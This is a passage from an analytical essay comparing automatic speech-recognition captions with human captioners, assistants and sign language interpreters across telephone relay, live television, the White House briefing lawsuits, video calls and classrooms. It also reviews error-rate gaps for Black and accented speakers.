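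ClearCaptions' 600 calls included static and background sound, which partly addresses the complaint about noise. The FCC also approved companies conditionally, for up to two years, and required them to report complaints every three months. Complaints are a weak check on accuracy, though, because users rarely learn about errors that look plausible.

Accents are a more serious concern for automatic captions. The FCC cited a 2020 study of speech recognition from five large technology companies, in which the average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. An average over many calls can hide a gap like this. Respeaking reduces the problem somewhat, but the assistant may also struggle with an unfamiliar accent, so a useful test would compare both services on the same speakers. The FCC treated the study as one reason to keep paying for assistants.

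Critics also feared that automatic captions would put older people and veterans at risk. Under ClearCaptions' plan, an assistant captions a 911 call if one is free, and otherwise the software does. If the software has also failed, the caller goes to the front of the queue for an assistant. The software's supplier promised to make reasonable efforts to keep it running 99.99% of the time, which allows about four minutes of failure a month. These measures deal well with the risk that no captions will appear, but they do not address whether the captions will be right when a frightened caller is trying to follow a dispatcher's instructions. ClearCaptions' three types of test call did not include emergencies.

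### The missing quality standard

FCC rules require captions to be competent, verbatim and fast enough to keep up with the conversation, but set no maximum error rate or delay. The FCC proposed measurable standards in *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021), but had still not adopted any when it set the new rates in 2024. The consumer group TDI objected that, without such standards, users lacked information about the quality of the services they used (*FCC Filing Application of Global Caption Inc*).

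In 2023 MITRE brought together captioning companies, researchers and advocates to work on how to measure caption quality. *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), the group's report, recommended using word error rate until a better measure was ready and applying the same thresholds to software and human assistants. The group did not set those thresholds, but it agreed unanimously that captions good enough for functional equivalence "may not be achievable today".

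That conclusion exposes a weakness in how the FCC approved automatic services. The FCC relied partly on evidence that these services did as well as the average company using assistants, but the assistants may never have provided functional equivalence either.

The FCC replied that it did not need a quality standard to see that it was paying too much for software. It was right, since the companies' own accounts showed the overpayment. But the lack of a standard did matter when InnoCaption asked for a higher rate for its stenographers. The FCC refused, partly because no definitive measurements showed that their captions were better. Without an agreed test, a company that offers a more expensive human service has no reliable way to prove that it deserves a higher rate.

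In May 2024 accessibility advocates asked the FCC to stop funding companies that did not let users choose a human assistant. TLPC's *IP CTS Reply Comment* (2024), from a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that being free to pick a different company does not help users when the software fails in the middle of a call. This is convincing, because nobody can change companies while a pharmacist is reading out a dose. Letting users switch to an assistant would also cost much less than having one on every call, because the fund pays the assisted rate only for the minutes in which an assistant takes part.

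### Older relay services and captions built into phones

Some people still use a TTY, a text telephone with a keyboard. In TTY relay, the user types, and an assistant reads the message aloud to the other person and types the reply. States must currently offer this service. In a notice adopted in November 2025, the FCC proposed to end that requirement and move users to internet-based services (Federal Register (2026)).

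People now use TTY relay for less than 2 million minutes a year within states, and it has become very expensive per minute. The fund's 2026–27 rate for calls between states is $9.17 a minute, based on what the states pay. At that rate, 2 million minutes would cost about $18 million a year, so ending the service would save little compared with the $1.56 billion the fund needs.

For the remaining TTY users, the realistic alternative is the human service they already have. The full FCC notice lists two replacements, IP CTS and IP Relay, and users of the latter type over the internet. A TTY user who does not speak could not rely on IP CTS, because it captions only the other person's side of the call. Both replacements also require a suitable device and an internet connection. The FCC asked the public how many TTY users remain, how old they are, what they earn and whether they have reliable broadband,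 so it did not yet know how many could switch. It suggested temporarily approving a national TTY provider for those who could not.

A second notice, adopted in January 2026, concerns automation in IP Relay (Federal Register, 2026). Some companies already offer a version in which software reads the user's typing aloud and transcribes the reply. The notice asks whether every IP Relay company should have to offer a human assistant, and whether human relay might otherwise disappear. It also warns about billing. In 2026–27 the fund pays $2.27 a minute for IP Relay and $0.95 for automatic captions, so a company that offers both in one app could earn more than twice as much by recording a captioned call as a relay call.

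Many states are also closing their older captioned telephone services, which run over ordinary phone lines. According to the policy tracker PRIA, one question in the 2025 notice is whether those users could move to IP CTS or to automatic captions built into their devices.

If a smartphone captions calls by itself, the realistic alternative to paying $0.95 for an automatic minute is captioning that costs the fund nothing. The case for paying would then depend on what the funded companies add, such as better accuracy, help with setup, a human assistant to switch to, or compliance with FCC rules on privacy and emergency calls. Many users could not switch to built-in captions yet. Only 61% of older Americans owned a smartphone in 2021, and a landline user who loses the funded service may be left with a louder handset and no captions.

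## Live television, where human captioners were already at work

On live television, as on captioned phone calls, automatic captions mostly took over work that people were already doing. US rules require captions on nearly every television programme, so a station that replaces a captioner with automatic captions cannot claim that its viewers would otherwise have been without captions.

### How software took over

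Until the mid-2010s, US broadcasters produced live captions in three ways, according to Thompson and colleagues. A stenographer typed them, a respeaker dictated them, or the newsroom fed the presenter's script into the captions. Using the script requires no captioner, but it leaves unscripted speech uncaptioned, such as an interview or a reporter's answer to a question.

Over the past decade, broadcasters have increasingly used ASR instead of human captioners. It is hard to say how far the change has gone, because usually only the broadcaster knows how it made a programme's captions. AI-Media's shift from respeaking to about 80% automatic live captions by early 2025 suggests the change has gone a long way.

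Viewers responded with what Thompson and colleagues call a "storm" of complaints that the new captions were worse than the old ones. Broadcasters replied that automatic speech recognition was at least as accurate as human captioners. Both could be right if they were counting different errors, since a caption can have few wrong words and still misspell the guest's name and run two speakers together.

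In TV Tech's *Is It Live, or Is It Automated Speech Recognition?*, Kevin Kilroy, the chief executive of the captioning company VITAC, called ASR captions an inferior copy of human ones. He said the software routinely gets names and technical terms wrong and handles accents, mumbling and background noise poorly. VITAC sold human captioning, and the article gives no measurements.

### What regulators ask for

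The FCC, which regulates US television as well as captioned calls, has set out best practices for captions in four areas: accuracy, timing, completeness and placement on the screen. It has not adopted a numerical score for any of them. This makes it hard for either a viewer or a station to prove whether captions got worse after the station switched to software.

Canada tried a numerical rule based on WER. Captioning companies objected, and live programmes soon proved unable to meet the target. Captioners often shorten fast speech so that viewers have time to read it, which raises the WER. According to *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, Canada dropped the rule in 2016 and turned to a version of the NER score, which British regulators had also adopted.

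Some people want the FCC to adopt NER as well. Consumer groups, including TDI, want any measure to be "technology-neutral", meaning it should treat captions the same however a broadcaster produced them. A score can do this only if it matches viewers' experience equally well for human and automatic captions. Thompson and colleagues set out to test that, and knew of no earlier study comparing NER scores with viewers' ratings.

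### The Gallaudet experiment

The researchers recorded live programmes from a cable service in the Washington area in 2024 and chose 70 clips, most of them under a minute long. They prepared four versions of each clip. Two used the captions broadcast with the programme, one with the original delay and one with the captions moved to match the sound. The other two used automatic captions from AppTek, one matched to the sound and one about two seconds late.

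Each of the 216 participants watched 16 different clips, usually four in each version, and 86 participants came back for a second set. They could turn the sound on or off, replay clips and change the size, colour and position of the captions. After each clip, they rated the quality of the captions and how much they had understood, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The 4,832 rated clips gave these averages:

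| Captions | Delay | Quality | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | None | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Automatic | None | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Broadcast | As aired, typically 7–12 seconds | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic | About 2 seconds | 4.81 | 5.49 |

Without delays, viewers rated automatic and human captions almost the same. The difference in quality was about 0.1 points, small enough to be due to chance. With delays, viewers rated automatic captions 1.14 points higher for quality and 0.75 points higher for understanding.

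The delay seems to explain nearly all of that lead. Broadcast captions were 8.5 seconds late on average and lost 1.43 points, or about 0.17 points per second. Automatic captions lost 0.39 points with a two-second delay, or about 0.20 per second. If the loss grows steadily with the delay, automatic captions that arrived eight seconds late would be about as unpopular as the broadcast ones.

Hard-of-hearing viewers, who often listen while they read, minded the delay most and rated late broadcast captions about two points lower. Delay can also confuse profoundly deaf viewers. One participant described seeing people on screen cheer, not knowing why, and then missing what came next while trying to work it out.

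The advantage of automatic captions in the delayed versions is probably a best case. The researchers measured the broadcast delay after the captions had passed through all the equipment between the captioner and the viewer, but they created the two-second delay by shifting the timing of the automatic captions. A station that sends automatic captions through the same equipment may delay them by several more seconds.

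The researchers thought that people had made most of the broadcast captions but could not check. If some came from software, the experiment partly compared software with software, which would make human and automatic captions look more alike than they are. Captions can also pick up errors between the captioner and the screen.

The broadcast captions were also poor by professional standards. They differed from what was said by 34% on WER, twice the figure for the automatic captions, and averaged 95.3 on NER. Only 11 of the 70 clips reached the NER pass mark of 98. Two or three serious errors are enough to fail a short clip, but an average of 95.3 is still poor. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one company's software matched the captions these viewers were getting, but weak evidence that it matches a good captioner.

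The averages also hide large differences between types of programme. The NER scores that the researchers published for each clip give these averages:

| Type of programme | Clips | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions and game shows | 14 | 96.0 | 90.2 |
| News | 12 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Talk shows | 17 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Sport | 13 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| Finance | 14 | 94.5 | 96.7 |

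Software did much worse than human captioners on game shows and clearly better on financial programmes, where viewers also gave the broadcast captions much lower ratings. A broadcaster that switched everything to software because of the overall average would make its game show captions worse.

### Whether the scores match what viewers think

Thompson and colleagues then compared the three scores with the ratings for the versions without delay. They measured the gap between the sources with Cohen's *d*, which here is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from clip to clip. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They also calculated how closely each score followed viewers' quality ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. (The table leaves out minus signs.)

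| Measure | Gap between sources (*d*) | Source that did better | Correlation with ratings, broadcast | Correlation with ratings, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.86 | Automatic | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ACE2 | 0.46 | Automatic | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| NER | 0.25 | Broadcast | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Viewers' quality rating | 0.13 | No clear difference | – | – |

The automatic captions had a much lower WER than the broadcast captions, but viewers saw little difference. This is probably because people and software make different kinds of mistake. The broadcast captions often left out whole stretches of speech, while the software tried to transcribe everything. In one news clip, the broadcast captions had a WER of 27% but an NER score of 98.9, so most of the differences had little effect on the meaning. A rule based on WER would penalise captioners for sensible shortening and reward stations for switching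 to software.

NER scores, by contrast, were slightly less favorable to automatic captions than viewers' ratings were. NER raters deducted points for missing speaker labels and wrong punctuation, as American captioning guidelines from 2008 recommend. Several participants said speaker labels mattered to them, but counting them did not make NER better than WER at predicting viewers' ratings.

All three scores distinguished good captions from bad ones much better for broadcast captions than for automatic ones. WER and viewers' ratings shared about 47% of their variation (the square of their correlation) for broadcast captions and 15% for automatic ones.

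Part of this drop may be a statistical effect. Correlations tend to shrink when scores vary less, and WER varied less among the automatic captions than among the broadcast ones. A standard correction would raise 0.39 to about 0.51, which is still well below 0.69. Reduced variation does not explain the drop for NER, because its scores varied slightly more among the automatic captions and its correlation with the ratings still fell.

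Thompson and colleagues treat viewers' ratings as the standard and conclude that the NER scores are biased. But the bias could instead be in the viewers' ratings. A deaf viewer who can't hear the audio may give a high rating to a fluent caption that is wrong, while a trained NER rater who has the original video would catch the error. If so, NER raters would be right to score automatic captions more harshly than viewers do.

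Hearing and hard-of-hearing participants preferred automatic captions more strongly than deaf participants did, which counts against that argument. If unnoticed errors were inflating the ratings, the viewers who could hear best should have liked automatic captions least. They may have liked seeing every word they heard. But participants only estimated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they had come away with false beliefs.

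The researchers were wary of turning any of these scores into a rule. Viewers often disagreed widely about the same clip, and a broadcaster that aims for a score may neglect what it doesn't measure. Thompson and colleagues thought reducing delays would be easier for regulators and achieve more.

### What earlier studies add

In the same team's 2024 study, *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and 17 hearing people watched television clips with the original live captions or with accurate captions that professionals had made from the recordings. The researchers removed the delay from all the captions. Both groups rated the captions made from recordings significantly higher for quality and for understanding. The study did not include automatic captions.

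Viewers in the 2026 experiment may therefore have rated the two kinds of captions alike because both were much worse than those a careful captioner can produce from a recording. Live captioners cannot reach that level, but some television that looks live is broadcast hours after it is recorded, and a broadcaster could give a captioner those hours to work on it.

The 2024 study also gives reason to be cautious about relying on viewers' ratings. In a pilot, 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers watched clips without sound and rated the accurate captions only 5.28 out of 7 on average. For two of the four accurately captioned clips, half the viewers said they had noticed errors. In the main study, hearing viewers complained about errors in the live captions much more than deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers did, probably because they could compare the captions with the speech.

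The correlation between WER and viewers' ratings also differed between the two studies. It was only about 0.36 to 0.44 in the 2024 study, compared with 0.69 for broadcast captions in the 2026 study. The later figure is probably more reliable because that study used about twice as many clips, but a regulator should not treat either as settled.

Automatic captions have done better in more recent comparisons that use NER. Thompson and colleagues cite several evaluations of US television in which human captions averaged over 98 and automatic ones generally fell short. By 2025, Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen had found the two very close. Yet an earlier paper by Romero-Fresco and Nazaret Fresno warned that even automatic captions that reached the threshold gave viewers a significantly worse experience than human ones. The Gallaudet ratings do not support that warning for ordinary American broadcasts,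 but they cannot rule it out for the best human captioners.

Results from other countries are mixed. On Spanish news, a respeaking system made fewer errors than a fully automatic one and was faster. Lucca and Pierri tested four speech recognition models on 50 hours of Italian television and found that the software could not fully replace captioners but made them more productive when they checked its output.

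### The displacement objection

De Meulder feared that technology brought in for times when no interpreter was available would end up replacing interpreters. The same objection applies to captions. People accept automatic captions because they are better than nothing. Institutions then stop paying captioners, who leave the trade. After some years there is nobody to hire, and the realistic alternative to automatic captions is no captions at all, partly because people accepted the software.

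Broadcasters did replace human captioners with software, which fits the first part of this story in one respect. But they defended the change by saying that the software was as good as the people it replaced, not that automatic captions were better than nothing. They were therefore comparing the software with professional captioners. Comparing it with the realistic alternative would have led to the same test, because the alternative was the captioner the station already employed.

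The objection is harder to answer if human captioning is getting worse. The broadcast captions in the 2026 experiment scored lower than those in earlier US studies. Thompson and colleagues wondered whether captions had declined across the country or whether they had happened to record weaker ones. They noted that VITAC, a top human captioning company in a 2020 evaluation, did not caption any of their clips. If competition from cheap software leads stations to spend less on human captioning, and the captions get worse as a result, the software can catch up without improving.

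A regulator could guard against this by comparing automatic captions with the station's captions from before the switch, or with a fixed professional standard, instead of with those now on air. NER would be safer than WER for this comparison because stations did not score better on it by replacing human captioners, but the Gallaudet results show that NER needs work before it can measure the quality of automatic captions well.

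The last part of the story, in which captioners disappear, is harder to test. The official US forecast is for no growth in jobs, rather than a collapse. Most other evidence on supply concerns courts, so it cannot show how television's use of ASR has affected the number of captioners. But captioners take years to train, so broadcasters could not quickly replace any they drove out of work.

Defenders of automatic captions reply that falling costs let broadcasters caption more. At 3Play Media's list prices for live events, the same budget covers about four times as many hours with software as with a professional captioner. This argument is strong for a town council that streams its meetings without captions.

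The case for automatic captions is weaker for US television, where nearly all programmes must already have captions. Software can widen coverage there mainly by filling gaps, such as the unscripted parts of a newscast at a station that used to caption only from its scripts. On programmes that already had a captioner, the broadcaster saves money, but viewers gain only if the new captions are faster or more accurate. A broadcaster could spend some of the savings on captioners for game shows, or on people who correct the software's output as it appears, but the FCC's best practices don't require this.

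### Captions instead of interpreters at the White House

Two lawsuits over White House press briefings tested whether captions could substitute for sign language interpreting. Both relied on the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans disability discrimination in federal programmes. Courts read the Act as requiring "meaningful access".

In August 2020, the NAD, which had also brought the complaint against Berkeley, and five deaf people sued because the White House had no ASL interpreter in view at its coronavirus briefings. All fifty state governors provided one at theirs. The White House answered that deaf people already had other ways to follow the briefings. It paid a contractor to caption its online videos, television networks added their own captions, and a full transcript usually appeared within hours.

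The plaintiffs said this was not enough. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) records that two younger plaintiffs complained that captions were often late and inaccurate. Three others, aged 66 to 92, had trouble understanding captions on complex subjects such as a pandemic. The head of the NAD added that many deaf people know virtually no English. Better captioning could fix the delays and errors, but even perfect captions would not solve these problems with comprehension.

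Judge James Boasberg sided with the plaintiffs. He wrote that captions and transcripts might be a reasonable accommodation in some circumstances, "but not here". The government had never argued that an interpreter would be too burdensome. From 1 October 2020, the White House had to show an interpreter in its online video of coronavirus briefings and offer the interpreter's video feed to television networks, according to the National Association of the Deaf (2020). The two sides settled after the White House adopted a policy of interpreting its press briefings on any subject.

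The White House stopped providing interpreters in January 2025, and the NAD sued again in May. The government again argued that captions and transcripts were sufficient. It also objected that making the president share a platform with interpreters would interfere with how he presented his message and image. Disability Scoop's *White House Says ASL Interpreters ‘Intrude’* (2025) reports that the government was still making this argument that December.

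Judge Amir Ali rejected both arguments in November 2025. The NAD had submitted evidence that many deaf Americans have little or no English, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. Ali wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that transcribing a briefing into a language people do not know "can hardly be called an accommodation at all". To address the concern about the president's image, an interpreter could work from another room and appear in a corner of the video, as the White House had arranged until recently.

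Ali ordered interpreting for publicly announced briefings by the president or the press secretary. The National Association of the Deaf (NAD) had also asked for it at events held by the vice president and the first and second ladies, but Ali found too little evidence to order that. According to the NAD's *Update on White House ASL Access* (2025), the White House later asked for an exception for briefings announced less than 24 hours ahead, and Ali refused.

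Neither ruling depended on whether a person or a machine had made the captions. A deaf viewer who reads little English may find a flawless transcript almost as useless as a mediocre one. Many other deaf people rely on captions, so an interpreter could not replace captions either. In 2025 the realistic alternative to captions alone was captions with an interpreter. The White House had provided both for about four years and never claimed that doing so was difficult.

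The cases give the displacement objection some support. After the White House withdrew its interpreters, it cited its captions as a reason it owed deaf viewers nothing more. It had not introduced the captions to replace interpreters, though, since it had offered them all along.

Both court orders were preliminary. The judges found the plaintiffs likely to win but did not decide the whole case. The government appealed against the second order within a week. One of its main arguments is that courts have no power to enforce this part of the Act against the White House, according to *National Association of the Deaf v. Trump* (2026) by the ACLU of D.C., a civil liberties group that filed a brief supporting the NAD. As of June 2026, the appeals court had not scheduled a hearing. If the court accepts that argument, it could overturn the order without ruling on whether captions are enough.

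## Conversations, meetings and classes without a captioner

The White House schedules its briefings, so it can book an interpreter or a captioner. Most conversations are unplanned, and nobody has the job of making them accessible. In a shop, at lunch with colleagues or in a corridor, the realistic alternatives to automatic captions are lip reading, pen and paper, or missing what people say.

### When somebody could book a captioner

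Whether hiring a professional captioner is realistic depends mostly on how much notice they get, how long people will talk and whether an institution is paying. Kushalnagar, Lasecki and Bigham reported in *A Readability Evaluation of Real-Time Crowd Captions in the Classroom* (2012) that captioners usually needed at least a few hours' notice and preferred to work in one-hour blocks. A weekly lecture or a large staff meeting is easy to schedule this way.

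McDonnell (2024), in *Understanding, Designing, and Theorizing Collective Access Approaches to Captioning-Mediated Communication*, imagines Alicia, a deaf student who has a captioner in class. Her project group decides to meet that evening, too late to book a captioner. In the 2019 version of the scenario, she lip-reads classmates who keep turning towards the whiteboard, and she gets home exhausted. In the 2024 version, the group can meet on a video call with automatic captions.

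It is fair to compare automatic captions with no captions for that meeting, but not for Alicia's lectures, where they would replace a captioner she already has. The university might be able to provide a captioner even for the evening meeting. If project groups often meet at short notice, it could keep a remote captioner on call.

### Phone apps, caption glasses and video calls

In spring 2019 Google launched Live Transcribe, a phone app developed with Gallaudet University. The user holds the phone near the speaker and reads the words on its screen. McDonnell cites more than a billion downloads by the end of 2023, though downloads don't measure how many people use the app. Otter works similarly and saves the transcript.

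Reading captions on a phone means looking away from the speaker's face. Caption glasses show the text on a small display in front of the wearer's eyes. Earlier studies of head-mounted displays, reviewed in *Social, Environmental, and Technical*, found that people in small groups benefited from seeing the captions and the speaker in the same field of view. But glasses do not make the captions more accurate unless their microphones pick up the speaker better than a phone's do.

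Background talk is a particular problem for automatic captions. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of speech systems in realistic conditions, found a four- to fivefold gap in performance between background music and background talk. Systems can largely separate music from speech, but background talk is itself speech. So a busy restaurant, where hardly anyone would book a captioner, is also one of the hardest places for the software.

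The software works better on video calls, because people usually sit close to their own microphones. Microsoft added live captions to Skype at the end of 2018 and to Teams in summer 2020. In spring 2020, Google made Meet, which already had captions, free to anyone with a Google account.

Zoom was slower to make captions free. In April 2020 Shari Eberts, an advocate for people with hearing loss, wrote an open letter asking video-calling companies for free automatic captions. It became a petition, *Provide Free Captions for People with Hearing Loss on Video Conferencing Platforms*, which argued that the pandemic had left many people, especially older ones, with few ways to reach family and friends. By November it had 58,000 signatures. Google and Microsoft had stopped charging for captions, but Zoom offered them only on paid plans that cost $200 a month, according to WBUR (2020). In December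 a class action accused Zoom of breaking the Americans with Disabilities Act by charging for captions, The Mighty reports.

*Zoom to provide automatic closed captioning for all free accounts* (Thorbecke, 2021) reports that on 24 February 2021 Zoom announced automatic captions for every free account, to arrive that autumn. Until then, hosts who needed captions could apply through an online form. A Gizmodo writer who applied faced a wait of one to two weeks. The writer thought the change should not have taken so long, and that it was probably due in part to public pressure, including a petition that had over 80,000 signatures by then. Iowa Public Radio's *Zoom Pledges Provide Closed Captioning For All Free Users* (2021) also credits the petition with the changes at Google and Microsoft. The timing is consistent with this, but the companies were also competing for millions of new users, so it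 is hard to say how much the campaign achieved alone.

The campaigners against "craptions" wanted creators to provide something better than automatic captions, but Eberts asked for automatic captions because a family call has no captioner and the software already existed. According to a University of Pittsburgh guide, Zoom advises using a human captioner or a service with guaranteed accuracy when a meeting has to meet accessibility requirements.

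### What happens in small groups

For *Social, Environmental, and Technical*, Emma McDonnell and colleagues interviewed 15 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who frequently used live captions. The researchers offered to arrange and pay for whatever communication support each person preferred for the interview, which took place in summer 2020. Eight chose ASL interpreters, five chose human captioners (CART), and only one chose automatic captions.

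Delay made it hard to join in. One man described a lag of about eight seconds, so people were still "talking" on his screen after they had finished. When he was anxious to say something, he ended up interrupting. Eight participants preferred not to use their voices. Captions conveyed only the other person's speech, so these participants had to type their replies, often on the same phone that was producing the captions.

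Some participants needed captions only as a backup. A student who interviewed people for a class project first asked them to repeat anything unclear, and looked at Live Transcribe only if that failed. The app helped this student with the few sentences that were still unclear after being repeated, so its average accuracy over the whole interview would be a poor measure of its value.

How well participants could take part depended a lot on the other people in the group. One participant's manager corrected the captions in the meeting chat and paused between topics to give him a chance to speak. Another's colleagues used hand signals to ask a speaker to slow down, speak up or spell a word. But the student with the class project sometimes gave up on discussions in another class and went home to wait for the transcript. Participants wanted captions to show who was speaking, how fast and how loudly,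 partly so that hearing people could see when they were causing trouble.

The interviews explain well why captions succeed or fail in a group, but they do not measure how much anyone understood. They also left out people who had tried captions and stopped using them.

### Online calls with a cochlear implant

*Preferences and Listening Efficiency of Adults With Cochlear Implants During Online Communication* (Perea Pérez, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared captions with the sound and view of the speaker's face that implant users would otherwise have on a call. The participants were 50 adults with cochlear implants and 50 people of similar age who used no hearing devices, though 30% of the second group reported slight hearing loss. Everyone took part at home with their usual equipment.

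Participants first watched three recorded, unscripted video calls. They could switch between sound only, sound with video, and video with captions. They then chose the version they would want if they were on the call. The captions came from YouTube's software in 2021. They were only moderately accurate and did not show who was speaking.

| Call | Implant users who chose captions | Comparison group who chose video without captions |
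|---|---|---|
| Poor sound and picture, some overlapping speech | 92% (46 of 50) | 64% |
| One slightly blurred picture | 69% | 80% |
| No technical problems | 63% | 72% |

Implant users said captions made listening less tiring and confirmed what they thought they had heard. Some also found it hard to divide their attention and missed facial expressions. The preference for captions looked stronger on the call with the worst quality, but the statistical evidence was weak. That call was also the only one with a non-native English speaker, so poor quality may not have been the only reason.

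The second task measured understanding. After each of 60 short BBC clips, participants picked three words they had heard, each from a list of four. The researchers combined accuracy and speed into one score and set the comparison group's average at 100%. Implant users reached about 60% with sound alone, 70% when they could also see the speaker, and 80% when captions were added.

Captions therefore added about as much as seeing the speaker's face had, but did not close the gap. The captions in this task had no errors, so automatic captions would probably have produced less than the ten-point gain. The evidence that implant users benefit from imperfect captions comes from the first task, which measured only preferences. All the calls were recordings, so nobody had to think of a reply while reading.

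### Accuracy in the classroom

In a classroom, it is often realistic to compare automatic captions with a professional captioner's. In *Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Captioning for Students*, Millett tested common tools on a fifteen-minute university lecture, a recording of that lecture and a three-person conversation. The table gives the percentage of words each tool got right.

| Captions | Live lecture | Recorded lecture | Group conversation |
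|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 99.8% | 99.9% | – |
| Otter | 99.7% | 99.7% | – |
| Google Slides | 97.7% | 95.4% | – |
| Interact Streamer | 93.6% | 89.8% | – |
| Ava | 87.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Microsoft Stream | – | 98.7% | – |
| YouTube | – | 98.0% | – |
| Microsoft Translator | – | – | 94.1% |

Otter nearly matched the professional captioner, while Ava got about one word in eight wrong in the same live lecture. Interact Streamer is aimed at settings such as classrooms, but it did worse than a little-known feature of Google's presentation software. Because accuracy varies this much between products, a university that approves "automatic captions" in general could be giving its students either good captions or poor ones.

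Most of the errors affected the meaning. When Millett stopped counting harmless errors, only two tools scored more than one percentage point better on any test. In one sentence about babies, "get mobile" became "get mauled up".

These were close to ideal conditions. Millett gave the lecture from a transcript, wearing a microphone, in a quiet room with sound-absorbing panels. The professional captioned the original lecture rather than this reading, so the software's task may have been easier. The three people in the group conversation read from a script and each spoke into their own phone. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), the best current system gets about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and 5–12% when they speak spontaneously.

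Millett concluded that the best tools were worth trying where the sound was good and the student was a strong reader. That is reasonable, but a university thinking of replacing CART should run the trial in its own lecture halls and include questions from the audience, which the lecturer's microphone may miss.

### Combining people and software

A class without a professional captioner may still have people who can help caption it. Kushalnagar and colleagues asked 20 undergraduates without captioning training to type as much of a lecture as they could. Software then merged their fragments into one transcript, on the assumption that different typists would miss different words.

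Forty-eight deaf and hearing students then rated how easy three silent transcripts were to follow, on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 5. The transcript made by student captioners averaged 3.15 and a professional's 3.08, while the median rating for automatic captions was 1. The 0.07 difference between the two averages is far too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that readers preferred the student captions to the professional ones.

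The typists' transcript ran at about 130 words a minute and the professional's at 180, so the typists probably left out a good deal. Some readers may have liked the slower pace, but nobody tested what they learned. The automatic captions came from Dragon NaturallySpeaking 11, a dictation program, which had not adapted to the speaker's voice. Current systems would do much better.

Now that software makes fewer errors, volunteers can correct its text instead of typing everything. In an experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, groups of three removed a third of the wrong words from automatic captions. They also removed 23% of the punctuation errors, although the researchers had told them to ignore punctuation. Delaying the sound by 10 or 20 seconds for some editors did not significantly improve the result, so there seems to be little reason to make readers wait.

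The editors learned less from the video because they were correcting its captions. They answered an average of 4 questions about it correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who had just watched it. A university could pay students from outside the class to correct the captions, but three editors at, say, $25 an hour each would cost $75 an hour, not vastly less than the starting CART rate of $108 in Massachusetts. The bigger advantage is that editors would be easier to find, because they don't need years of training.

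Deaf and hard-of-hearing people in the same project's focus groups valued the human effort for its own sake. One called professional captioners' mistakes "forgivable", while others found automatic captions irritating and unreliable. They did not see the edited captions, though, so it is unclear whether they would have felt the same about volunteers' mistakes.

Software can also help a professional. Wu, Kleiver and Jain, in *CARTGPT*, built a system for the gaps that captioners leave when they cannot make out a word. A language model reads the text before the gap and an automatic transcript of the same speech, then fills in the missing words. The researchers tested it on 39.7 hours of recordings with added noise:

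| Captions of noisy speech | Words right |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition alone | 71.7% |
| CART captioners alone | 83.4% |
| CART captioners with the language model | 89.0% |

The combination removed about a third of the captioners' errors. The captioners alone were nearly 12 points more accurate than the software alone, a much larger lead than in Millett's quiet room. A university that compares captioners with software only in good conditions will underestimate how much captioners improve accuracy in bad ones.

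When the model fills a gap with a wrong guess, the reader can't tell that anything was missing, and an accuracy score does not capture this risk. Wu and colleagues tried the system with only three deaf or hard-of-hearing people, who rated their own comprehension higher with it. A safer design might mark the words the model supplied.

All of these methods need somebody there to type or correct, so they don't help with a chance meeting in a corridor. But if a university could organise editors or a captioner with software support for a scheduled seminar, it should compare unedited automatic captions with those options as well as with no captions.

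### Whose words the captions get wrong

Automatic captions can work well for most speakers in a group and fail for one. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested one system on about five minutes of speech from each of 13 people. The average error rate was 9.88%, and nine of the speakers had rates of 6–8.5%, but a speaker called Matthew had a rate of 32.39%. A deaf colleague in a meeting with these people could follow most of them but would miss much of what Matthew said, a problem the average doesn't show.

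These differences often follow race and dialect. A 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The FCC cited the study as a reason to keep paying for human assistants.

Newer systems make far fewer errors, but the inequality remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine models on short prompted recordings made on mobile devices, and Black speakers had the highest error rate with every one. The most accurate model got 4.73% of words wrong overall. Among the more accurate models, the error rate for Black speakers was at least 2.28 times that of the group with the lowest rate. For three versions of Whisper, the ratio was between 3.13 and 4.04.

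These ratios are larger than the one in the 2020 study, where Black speakers' error rate was about 1.8 times white speakers'. But the recordings differed, and the newer ratios compare Black speakers with whichever group had the fewest errors, so the increase does not establish a trend. For someone reading captions, the number of errors matters more than the ratio. The model with the smallest ratio in the 2026 study got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong, and its ratio was small only because it made many errors for every group. Still, doubling even a low error rate can matter. In the German video experiment, viewers found captions with about 5% of words wrong significantly easier to understand than those with about 10%.

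Ordinary conversation is harder to caption automatically than prompted speech. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five systems on conversational African American English and found error rates from 28.5% to 56.4%. All five were small or old, so the best current systems would probably do better.

Foreign accents also raise error rates. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, error rates were 1.5 to 2 times as high for people speaking English as a second language as for native speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents did not reliably shrink in newer systems. The error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose from one generation to the next, by as much as 65 percentage points. A deaf employee could therefore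 lose access to a colleague's speech after a software update.

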